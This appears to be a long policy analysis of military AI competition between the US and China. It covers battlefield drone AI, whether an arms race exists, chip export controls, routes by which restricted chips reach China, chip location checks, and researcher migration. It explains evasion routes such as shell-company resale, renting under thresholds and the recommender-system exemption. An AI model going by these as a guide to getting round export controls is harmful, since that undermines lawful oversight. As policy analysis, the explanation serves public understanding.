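Combat gives developers feedback they can't get from a test range. Kempkey and colleagues report that Russia and Ukraine have both used the war to improve AI-assisted targeting, drone autonomy and countermeasures to jamming, and that development cycles have shrunk from years to months. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise a target in the last phase of flight. Bego cautions against overstating how autonomous these weapons are, since AI mostly helps drone pilots lock on to targets and get past jamming.

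Kempkey and colleagues argue that smaller wars like this one can speed up an arms race between great powers. What the combatants learn spreads to their partners. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build drones in Russia. Iran learns from Russia's use of its Shahed designs and applies the lessons to weapons that later reach the Houthis and Hezbollah. Other armies also see what worked and want it. Several have moved money into autonomous systems and drone defences. If leaders decide that large numbers of cheap machines win wars, each will want to build more than its rival.

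Whether this makes a great-power war more likely is a separate question. The paper writes the risk as

$$P(\text{great-power war}) = E \times R_{\text{crisis}} \times R_{\text{escalation}}$$

where $R_{\text{crisis}}$ is the usual rate of crises between great powers, $R_{\text{escalation}}$ is the rate at which crises become wars, and $E$ is a multiplier for the effect of smaller wars. An $E$ of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference, and a higher value means that they make relations between the great powers less stable. Kempkey and colleagues do not put a number on $E$. They judge only that testing in smaller wars is "somewhat likely" to raise it as AI advances, and say that the effect may be modest.

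They give three reasons to expect a rise. If leaders believe that AI favours the attacker, each side has a reason to strike first. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. And arms races are most dangerous between states that are already rivals, as the United States and China are. But the war in Ukraine may be evidence against the first reason, because cheap drones and constant surveillance now inflict ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks. Some of the new spending on autonomous weapons might have happened without the war.

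Most of this evidence concerns small vision systems on drones, which are far from frontier AI. The American bombing of Iran is a closer example of a frontier model being tested in war, since US Central Command reportedly used Claude to help identify targets. However, one press report is not much evidence of a trend.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. Scholars use the term when two competing countries drive each other's military spending above normal levels, as with battleships in the early twentieth century. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI accounted for about 1% of the Pentagon's budget. He said officials' spending suggests that their top priority is the Joint Strike Fighter, even though they may say it is AI.

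He sees a competition over adoption instead. He estimates that leading American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, while the US military is at least five and perhaps ten years behind the frontier in using AI. On those figures, a year's lead in the laboratory gives no advantage on the battlefield. The armies that did well with tanks and aircraft were often the first to work out how to use them, rather than the first to get them.

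These figures may be out of date. Bloomberg's estimate was a couple of years old when Scharre cited it, and the interview predates the Pentagon's chatbot platform and its target of deploying new models within 30 days. If the armed forces could make serious use of a model that quickly, a six-month lead would matter much more. They can't yet, judging by the official who worked much faster with Claude at home than on government systems. Scharre's point about adoption still holds, though for chatbots the delay is now clearly shorter than five years.

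Calling AI competition an arms race matters less for safety than believing it is one. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warned that the mere perception of an arms race could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Hegseth has since come close to recommending this, saying in a statement quoted by Lawfare that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what people intend. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, finds that arms-race language shapes budgets, military planning and industrial policy even though the technology depends on private firms. A commentary published by the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, argues that a winner-takes-all approach could make AI-related conflicts and disasters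 more likely.

### How much of the speed is military?

Competition between companies is a simpler explanation for the pace of frontier AI, and the spending figures support it.

| Spending | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large US cloud companies, on data centres and other infrastructure | 2025 | over $300 billion | Bego |
| Pentagon research, development and testing of all kinds | 2025 | about $140 billion | Pruet and colleagues |
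| Private investment in defence of all kinds | 2025 | over $48 billion | Bego |
| Pentagon contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | July 2025 | up to $0.8 billion | CDAO |

These figures measure different things, and a contract ceiling is not money spent, but the differences between them are too large for that to explain. Even if all the private defence investment had gone into AI, it would have come to less than a sixth of what the cloud companies spent. The Pentagon's wider business with large technology companies is larger. Bego cites an estimate of $53 billion in contracts between 2018 and 2022, or about $11 billion a year. That is useful income, but it couldn't pay for the current build-out.

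The events of September 2026 also suggest that companies were mainly responding to competition from each other. Three rival chief executives endorsed Amodei's call within a week, and the pact that Altman described was between AI companies. If they had been racing mainly to satisfy the Pentagon, an agreement among themselves would not have removed the pressure to race. This evidence isn't conclusive, because no agreement with Chinese developers was available and the executives may have worried about them too.

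Direct military demand probably accounts for at most a few per cent of the money behind frontier AI. It explains much more of the speed at which armed forces adopt finished models, since the Pentagon set its own 30-day target. Its effect on regulation is the hardest to estimate because American politicians cite China and economic growth together, so nobody can say whether Trump would have accepted a slowdown if China had been years behind.

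A fall in AI investment would be a good test of whether commerce or military rivalry sets the pace of the AI race. Bego thinks it could push developers from expensive frontier models to cheaper open ones, as one would expect if commerce sets the pace. If governments instead stepped in to keep frontier development going for strategic reasons, military rivalry would be driving the race much more directly than it does now.

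## How do advanced chips reach a rival's military, and what do export controls achieve?

Chips are the easiest ingredient of frontier AI for a leading state to control. They can't be copied like a file of model weights, and few companies can make good ones. The American firm Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. A frontier developer also needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a data centre with 100,000 of them is hard to hide because it draws more than 100 megawatts of power.

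American law applies to these chips even though a Taiwanese factory makes them. Under the "foreign direct product rule", US export controls cover a foreign-made chip if its maker uses certain American technology or software, as all the leading factories do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence for controlled goods and rarely get one.

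According to *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026), a foreign army can benefit from American chips either by obtaining them itself or by adopting a model that a civilian company trained on them. An army may need only a few dozen chips, while a company that trains a frontier model needs a thousand times as many. That difference largely determines what export controls can and can't do.

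### US rules since 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send China the most capable chips, such as Nvidia's A100, or the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the controls to cover them. In December 2024 BIS added more chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

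Chinese companies could still design a chip and have a foreign factory make it. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) addressed this by requiring factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced chip was meant for an AI data centre, and therefore needed a licence, unless they could show otherwise. The same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing and covered the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

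The rules began to loosen in December 2025, when President Trump moved to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip well above the old limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Among other conditions, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer must stop blacklisted organisations from using them remotely.

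The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules again with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are too likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. A second part of the rule covers data centres anywhere that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements, and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

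The rule appeared during a scandal at Nvidia. Press reports that month cited unnamed US officials who suspected that Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed, was a Chinese spy. She had been in a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed supplied American computing power to Chinese customers. Beijing called the allegations "entirely groundless" (*US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026). Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and does not believe he ever gave her confidential information. He resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had unanimously reinstated him. A committee of independent directors is continuing its investigation. On the day of his return, BIS put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity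 List.

### The routes into China

The simplest route is a licensed sale. Stan (2026) reports in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the third quarter of 2026. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them. The civilian developers whose models the army adopts can legally buy these chips, although the army and blacklisted universities can't.

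Smugglers move chips without a licence, often by selling them to a shell company in a third country that ships them to China. Small suppliers there can then resell them to anyone. Bresnick finds no sign that American companies supply the Chinese military directly, but thinks third-party distributors probably do. After two or three resales, the manufacturer may not know who has its chips.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many chips smugglers have moved. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary from December, puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion but doesn't explain the figure. Reuters identified Chinese computing projects worth more than $3 billion that use restricted chips (cited in 吳, 2026, *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告*), though a project's cost also includes buildings and other equipment. In 2026, American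 authorities arrested the owner of one IT supplier over a single alleged $300 million scheme to smuggle AI servers (linked from Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*).

A user can also rent chips. Inside China, a university can pay a local company for time on its servers without owning a restricted product, and a foreign inspector is unlikely to find out. Chinese developers can also rent entire data centres abroad. Bresnick names ByteDance and Alibaba among the companies that train language models on American chips in third countries. The chips never enter China, and the controls largely allowed such rentals until November 2026.

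BIS now requires a licence only when "total processing performance" exceeds 12 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so 12 million is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that the operator has linked into one system. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above that level have 90 days to get a licence.

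A company could try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That wouldn't help much with training a frontier model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. It would work better for running a finished model, since each site can answer its own queries.

A more serious weakness may be the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what to show people on shopping sites and social media. BIS considers these systems less of a threat. But ByteDance, which owns TikTok, also trains large language models, and both kinds of work can run on the same chips. Enforcing the rule would require finding out what customers do with the chips, which is much harder than counting them.

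### What the purchase records contain

The best evidence that restricted chips reach military institutions comes from Chinese procurement notices. Reuters reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips or renting time on them from Chinese suppliers. Several of these institutions had close ties to the defence industry or did military research.

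The clearest case is Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, reports that the university's management school bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan in total, or roughly $62,000 each. The seller was Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, a little-known local company.

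The university also rented chips through five contracts. In January its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, for 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, to use servers with eight H200s each. The school wanted them for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results). Other rentals covered eight A100s and eight A800s. In April another institute at the university paid 375,000 yuan for computing on at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluid flow.

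Renting was much cheaper than buying. If each January contract covered a single server, the school paid about 7,900 yuan per chip per month. At that rate, the October purchase price of an H200 would cover more than four years of rent. A small research group therefore has little reason to buy smuggled chips if a local company will rent them out.

These records show that a blacklisted university obtained restricted chips, but they contain little about how the chips got to China. A licensed buyer might have resold them, or a smuggler might have brought them in. The records also don't show that the university used the chips for weapons. A management school could want two H200s for teaching and research, and fluid simulation is useful for designing both missiles and bridges.

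C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined a larger set of contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, identifies at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, which makes them harder for regulators to spot, and the sellers were often regional companies without an established licence to sell Nvidia products.

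The examples in the C4ADS paper are weaker than its total of 56 contracts suggests. Only one of the four procurements it describes is a signed contract that names restricted AI processors (four A100s for a state-owned telecommunications institute). Of the others, one was for networking equipment and servers for a hospital, one was for a facial-recognition server, and one was a tender that had not led to a purchase. Some of the military connections are indirect. But 56 is a minimum, because C4ADS could count only the contracts it found.

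Tenders from the armed forces are more direct evidence of military demand. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a Chinese military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to study electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A unit that asked for ten million core-hours of supercomputing in July 2024 required the supplier to offer V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware from 2023 to 2026. They can't estimate how much of this hardware the army uses, and many of the tenders they read require Chinese technology instead.

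### A few dozen chips or a hundred thousand

The chips in all the purchases C4ADS found would be far too few to train a frontier model, but they are plenty for many other things a military laboratory does.

| Chips | Use |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling, in a Chinese military tender |
| At least 24 A100s | Structural and fluid simulation, in a university rental |
| At least 56 of several types | Every purchase in the C4ADS count |
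| About 760 H200s | Remote use by Chinese companies that triggers the November 2026 rule |
| 100,000 or more | Training a frontier model |

A rule of thumb explains why adapting a model takes so much less than building one. The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. Suppose a laboratory downloads a model with 70 billion weights and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of its own documents. That takes about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations. An H200 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and if it achieves 40% of that in practice, a server with eight of them finishes in under four hours.

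Training one of the largest models of 2025 took roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. That would take the same server about 5,000 years, or 100,000 H200s about five months. The laboratory can skip this training because a developer with far more chips has already done it and published the weights.

Export controls are therefore a poor way to keep a university from fine-tuning a model or simulating a missile. Even very good enforcement would let through a few dozen chips, which is enough for this work. Bresnick points out that several military applications of computer vision, such as recognising objects in images, don't necessarily require advanced chips.

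The controls have a better chance of slowing the companies that train new models. A developer that wanted 100,000 H200s at the price Northwestern Polytechnical paid would have to spend more than $6 billion, find suppliers able to deliver them, and keep them running without the manufacturer's support. Slowing these companies would also affect the Chinese army, which adopts models from commercial developers such as DeepSeek. The most useful control on the military may therefore be one that delays DeepSeek's next model, even if it doesn't mention the military.

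That argument depends on cutting off large-scale supply, which the United States hasn't done so far. At about $30,000 a chip, the average in the C4ADS contracts, Nvidia's licensed sales in the third quarter of 2026 would amount to about 80,000 chips. Those sales were worth about 1,400 times as much as everything C4ADS found in six and a half months. If the $10 billion figure for restricted chips in China is roughly right, smugglers have also supplied enough for a frontier cluster, although the chips may be spread among many owners who can't use them together. Licensed sales and foreign data centres probably matter far more to the quality of Chinese models than cases like the two H200s at a blacklisted university.

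### Can a chip prove where it is?

AsiaOne reports that members of both parties in Congress want chip-tracking requirements. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require makers of advanced chips to include a way to check where the chips are.

Satellite positioning is a poor fit, because data centres are indoors and a smuggler can fake the signal. A more promising method measures time. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

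$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

Here $t$ is the round-trip time and $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look closer. The chip doesn't have to reveal anything about its work.

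The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted it could leave a small device in Singapore to respond to the location checks while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A thief could also disconnect a chip from the internet, so regulators would have to question the buyer whenever a chip stopped responding. Chips already in China may not have the feature.

Location checks would help most against smuggling. They would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, since the chips are where the exporter said they would be. They might also miss sales like the one to Northwestern Polytechnical, because if the H200s entered China legally and a supplier resold them, a check that identifies only the country would find nothing wrong. Both cases require someone to verify who the customer is. C4ADS recommends stricter checks on intermediaries, and BIS already requires data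 centres and exporters to find out who owns and controls their customers, but those checks depend on the honesty and competence of companies that profit from the sale.

### Do the controls keep China behind?

The strongest official endorsement of the controls comes from the *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026 by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000. Stan quotes its finding that China has far less compute than the United States, "largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips". The report also found that chips from Huawei and Cambricon still lag those from Nvidia and AMD, and that China trails in memory, chipmaking tools and software.

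Output figures support the first half of the finding. Bresnick cites a report that Huawei will make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors will produce. China makes more than this in total, since the figure counts only one company's newest product, but the gap is still very large. The second half, that controls are the main cause, is harder to establish. China would be behind in chipmaking even without controls, because Taiwanese and American firms had a long head start. The effect of the controls is the difference between the computing capacity Chinese developers have and what they would have had if they could buy freely from Nvidia. That difference is probably large, given how many Nvidia chips they bought when they could.

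Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the controls useless. Hale reports a similar finding in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (2026). Jensen Huang makes a related argument that selling to China keeps Chinese customers reliant on American technology and preserves American leadership. If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will find it harder to win them over, and Nvidia can spend the revenue on research.

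Bresnick replies that China's leaders decided more than a decade ago that dependence on foreign chips was a weakness, and that they know Washington could cut off supplies at any time. Even if the controls are paused, Bresnick argues, they will keep subsidising domestic chipmakers while Chinese companies buy American chips for as long as they can. As evidence, Bresnick notes that Beijing recently told data centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers.

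That instruction also supports part of Huang's argument. Beijing wouldn't need a quota if Chinese companies already preferred Huawei, so it apparently agrees with Huang that Nvidia's sales take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. But the quota also shows that Beijing won't let the dependence last. Selling more chips might slow Huawei for a while, but it would also give China better models in the meantime.

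Huang has also said that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips and doesn't need them. The army's preference for domestic hardware in many tenders supports the first claim, but its repeated requests for A100s and H100s count against it. Those requests don't prove that the army needs the chips, since it may want them and still be able to manage without them. Huang used to say with certainty that Nvidia's chips were not reaching China illegally. When House members questioned him on 1 December, he mostly answered that he did not know or did not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. Two days later, when some senators accused him of lying about sales in China, he replied that his statements had been truthful.

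For each of the two policies, *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. Under the looser policy, the government lets Chinese firms rent American chips through American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, it stops H200 sales and enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access.

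| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

At any given rate of growth in Chinese chipmaking, the stricter policy leaves the United States further ahead. Critics argue that the policy itself affects that growth. In the strongest version of their argument, strict controls cause fast growth and loose ones cause slow growth, so we should compare the stricter policy in the last column with the looser policy in the column before it. Even then, strict controls give the United States a bigger lead in 2027 and the same fivefold advantage in 2030.

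The downside of strict controls would come later, when China had a strong chip industry and the United States had lost its means of control. Whether the controls are worth it depends on how important the next few years are. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2030 should favour strict controls, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to worry about Huawei. Rhodium's numbers are projections based on guesses about smuggling and Chinese production that could easily be wrong. Rhodium thinks Washington will probably end up between the two policies.

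Bresnick calls export controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time. That seems about right, but the delay so far is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. The United States has a roughly fivefold advantage in the United Nations panel's supercomputer figures, yet in early 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Chinese developers must be making up for much of their chip shortage with better methods, not all of which they have to invent themselves.

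## What do researchers and published work carry across borders?

Chinese developers can read about many of these methods. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most language models, and for years afterwards leading laboratories described most of their work in public papers. People who change employers or go home after a degree take other methods with them. Almost all of this is legal, and much of it is how science normally works.

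### What a paper leaves out

A paper usually describes the design that worked and leaves out most of the ones that failed. Suppose a team has twenty promising ideas, and each takes a week on a thousand chips to test. If a new colleague already knows that seventeen of them fail, the team saves seventeen weeks of machine time. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and unreleased models, not the final training of released ones, so the savings could be large. They matter most to developers with few chips, such as Chinese companies limited by export controls.

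People also know how to keep a large training run stable. Engineers watch the "loss", a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. It should fall slowly, but sometimes it jumps, and the model may not recover. The engineers then restart from a copy saved before the jump, and either skip some data or adjust the weights in smaller steps. Someone who has done this before can better judge which jumps will correct themselves. If a chip costs $2 an hour, each day lost to a bad guess on a 100,000-chip cluster wastes nearly $5 million.

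Researchers can write down some of what they know. DeepSeek's paper on R1 has a section on unsuccessful attempts, which explains why the team gave up on two methods other laboratories were also exploring. A sense of which idea to try next is harder to write down.

A company reveals information when it releases a product, even if it doesn't publish its methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning and showed that accuracy rose with more training and more thinking time, but it kept the details secret. Rivals now knew that the approach worked and was worth a lot of compute. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. The o1 release doesn't fully explain R1, because DeepSeek had already published a reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024. Still, a developer that wants to hide this kind of information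 has to keep its best models off the market.

### American laboratories publish less and Chinese ones publish more

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its mix of training data and the compute used to train it. OpenAI left all of these out of its March 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Other American developers also disclose less than they used to. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, longer than the recent gap between the best closed and open models. These companies still publish a good deal about safety testing and how models work inside, but much less about how to train new ones.

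Chinese developers have filled part of the gap. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model gave the number of weights, the amount of training data, the chip-hours and many engineering details. American developers can read this report and the one on R1 without publishing anything in return.

Published training methods can cross borders in both directions. In late 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States published Muon, a new rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried it on much larger models and found that it could make training unstable. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a fix that anyone, including developers in the United States, can now use.

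In an older example, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing invented ResNet, which made very deep networks trainable by adding each block's input back to its output. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites Nature's finding that the ResNet paper is the most cited research of this century. Nearly all generative models use the idea. Kaiming He now works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind.

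### Where AI researchers study and work

The best regular count of elite AI researchers is based on who publishes at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference, about 40% of the total. It treats the country of a person's first degree as their origin. It uses the career histories that researchers enter themselves on the conference's submission site, according to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

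| Share of elite AI researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 57% | 69% |

China's share of the workforce rose by 14 percentage points. Roughly half of that increase came from growth in the number of Chinese graduates in the field, and the other half from more of them working in China. American visa policy can affect where graduates work, but it has little influence on how many good computer scientists Chinese universities produce.

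The figures probably overstate how far the United States has fallen. The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. When a company stops publishing, its researchers drop out of the count even though they haven't moved. This may partly explain why Google, the top institution in 2022, has lost first place to Peking University.

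The United States still attracts far more researchers than it loses. In the Carnegie sample, it had 2,145 more researchers than had earned their undergraduate degrees there, while China had 1,729 fewer. For every researcher of American origin in China, 30 of Chinese origin worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. That ratio shows how rarely Americans move to China, but it doesn't count Chinese researchers who return home.

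*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked researchers from a random sample of NeurIPS 2019 papers. In 2019, 100 of them had a first degree from China and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Because the sample is small, the true share who went to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The study also leaves out people who arrived after 2019, who may be less settled.

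The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and in 2023 started Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3. So a few people can matter a great deal, although nobody knows whether Yang would have built a similar company if he had earned his doctorate in Beijing.

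The number of scientists returning to China is also rising across science as a whole. *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026), from Stanford University's research centre SCCEI, counts 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the nearly 10,000 who returned over the period came from the United States. But these figures are not specific to AI and stop before the AI boom.

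### How much of DeepSeek came from abroad?

Two studies from the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford, examine the Chinese developer DeepSeek. One of them, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), traces the careers of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Only 24% had any ties to the United States, and most of those had spent just one year there.

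The Hoover Institution update of June 2026 adds two more papers, including the one on DeepSeek's V4 model, and brings the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 whose affiliations could be found, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. So a Chinese company can get close to the frontier with a team trained mostly in China, and guarding American universities can't prevent that.

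Experience abroad may still matter. Eighty of the authors had held an American affiliation, and they were the most cited group in the study. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole careers in China, a much lower share than in the whole group. But citations are an imperfect measure of what someone contributed to a model, and some citations came after DeepSeek was famous.

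In the study, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. That figure doesn't measure how many Chinese researchers leave America, because the study started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Most of them would be in China even if almost every Chinese researcher in America stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America, so their 10% is a much better estimate of how many leave.

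### Recruiting researchers and keeping them in

China's government has long tried to bring scientists home. Its Thousand Talents Plan, begun in 2008, offered returning researchers pay, housing and laboratory money. The government stopped promoting the plan after American investigators took an interest in it, but Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $700,000. China has more recently added a visa for scientists and generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

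These schemes have attracted few foreigners. Carnegie's percentages imply that only a hundred or so of the roughly 4,200 researchers it found in China had earned their first degree outside the country. Recruiters have had more success with Chinese graduates abroad, but it is hard to say how many would have returned anyway for a good job or to be near their parents.

Accepting such an offer is normally just a career move. A researcher who hides it from an American funding agency that requires disclosure may break the law, and one who copies an employer's confidential files has stolen them. But an engineer who joins a competitor is allowed to bring general skills and experience, whether the competitor is in the United States or China.

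China also worries about losing people. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) recounts a May Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. The restrictions are not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover. All of this comes from unnamed sources.

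Published rules in force since 15 September 2026 let Chinese authorities stop citizens from leaving the country who have broken technology export rules and could endanger China's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that officials can define such offences vaguely.

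The controls were partly a response to the American company Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, which Beijing later ordered Meta to undo. Bloomberg also noted that the controls may push ambitious researchers to leave early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. In that case, China would lose some of its future top researchers while keeping its current ones.

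### What would it cost to close the door?

The United States has more to lose from this kind of policy because it relies heavily on researchers from abroad. The Economist found that about 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, the same share as had one from the United States. It also found, according to 凤凰网, that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university.

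A rough calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose the United States had kept out all 100 researchers in the 2019 sample, and they had worked in China instead. Let $s$ be the share who in fact stayed in America and $r$ the share who went to China. Each researcher is worth $v$ to the country where they work, and each returnee takes home extra knowledge worth $k$. Keeping everyone out costs the United States $sv$ and gives China the same amount, but denies China $rk$. If only the difference between the two countries matters, exclusion pays when

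$$\frac{k}{v} > \frac{2s}{r}$$

With $s = 0.87$ and $r = 0.10$, each returnee would have to take home the value of 17 researchers to justify a general ban. If half returned and half stayed, the threshold would be 2. The calculation treats all researchers as equally valuable, which they aren't, and some of those turned away would go to London or Singapore. Still, a general ban is hard to justify unless far more people leave than Sheehan and Zhuang found.

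American policy has not gone that far. A proclamation President Trump signed in May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to bodies that support military-civil fusion. This is more defensible than a blanket ban because it at least depends on what an institution does, but a student's old university is weak evidence of what the student will do. Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, has called for the proclamation's repeal because American progress depends on Chinese talent. The Trump administration has also proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, the main permit for skilled foreign workers. A leading AI company could easily pay that for a researcher it wanted, but a university or small start-up often couldn't.

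Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks elite researchers will still find ways to move despite tighter visas, but students and mid-career engineers will find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). That would keep some working knowledge out of China, but American laboratories would also lose students who might have stayed for thirty years.

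Even good vetting of individuals mostly flags innocent people, because thieves are rare. Suppose ten of 10,000 applicants intend to steal secrets. A background check that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag about 500 innocent people. Using nationality as a warning sign would make this worse, because it barely helps predict which individual is a thief.

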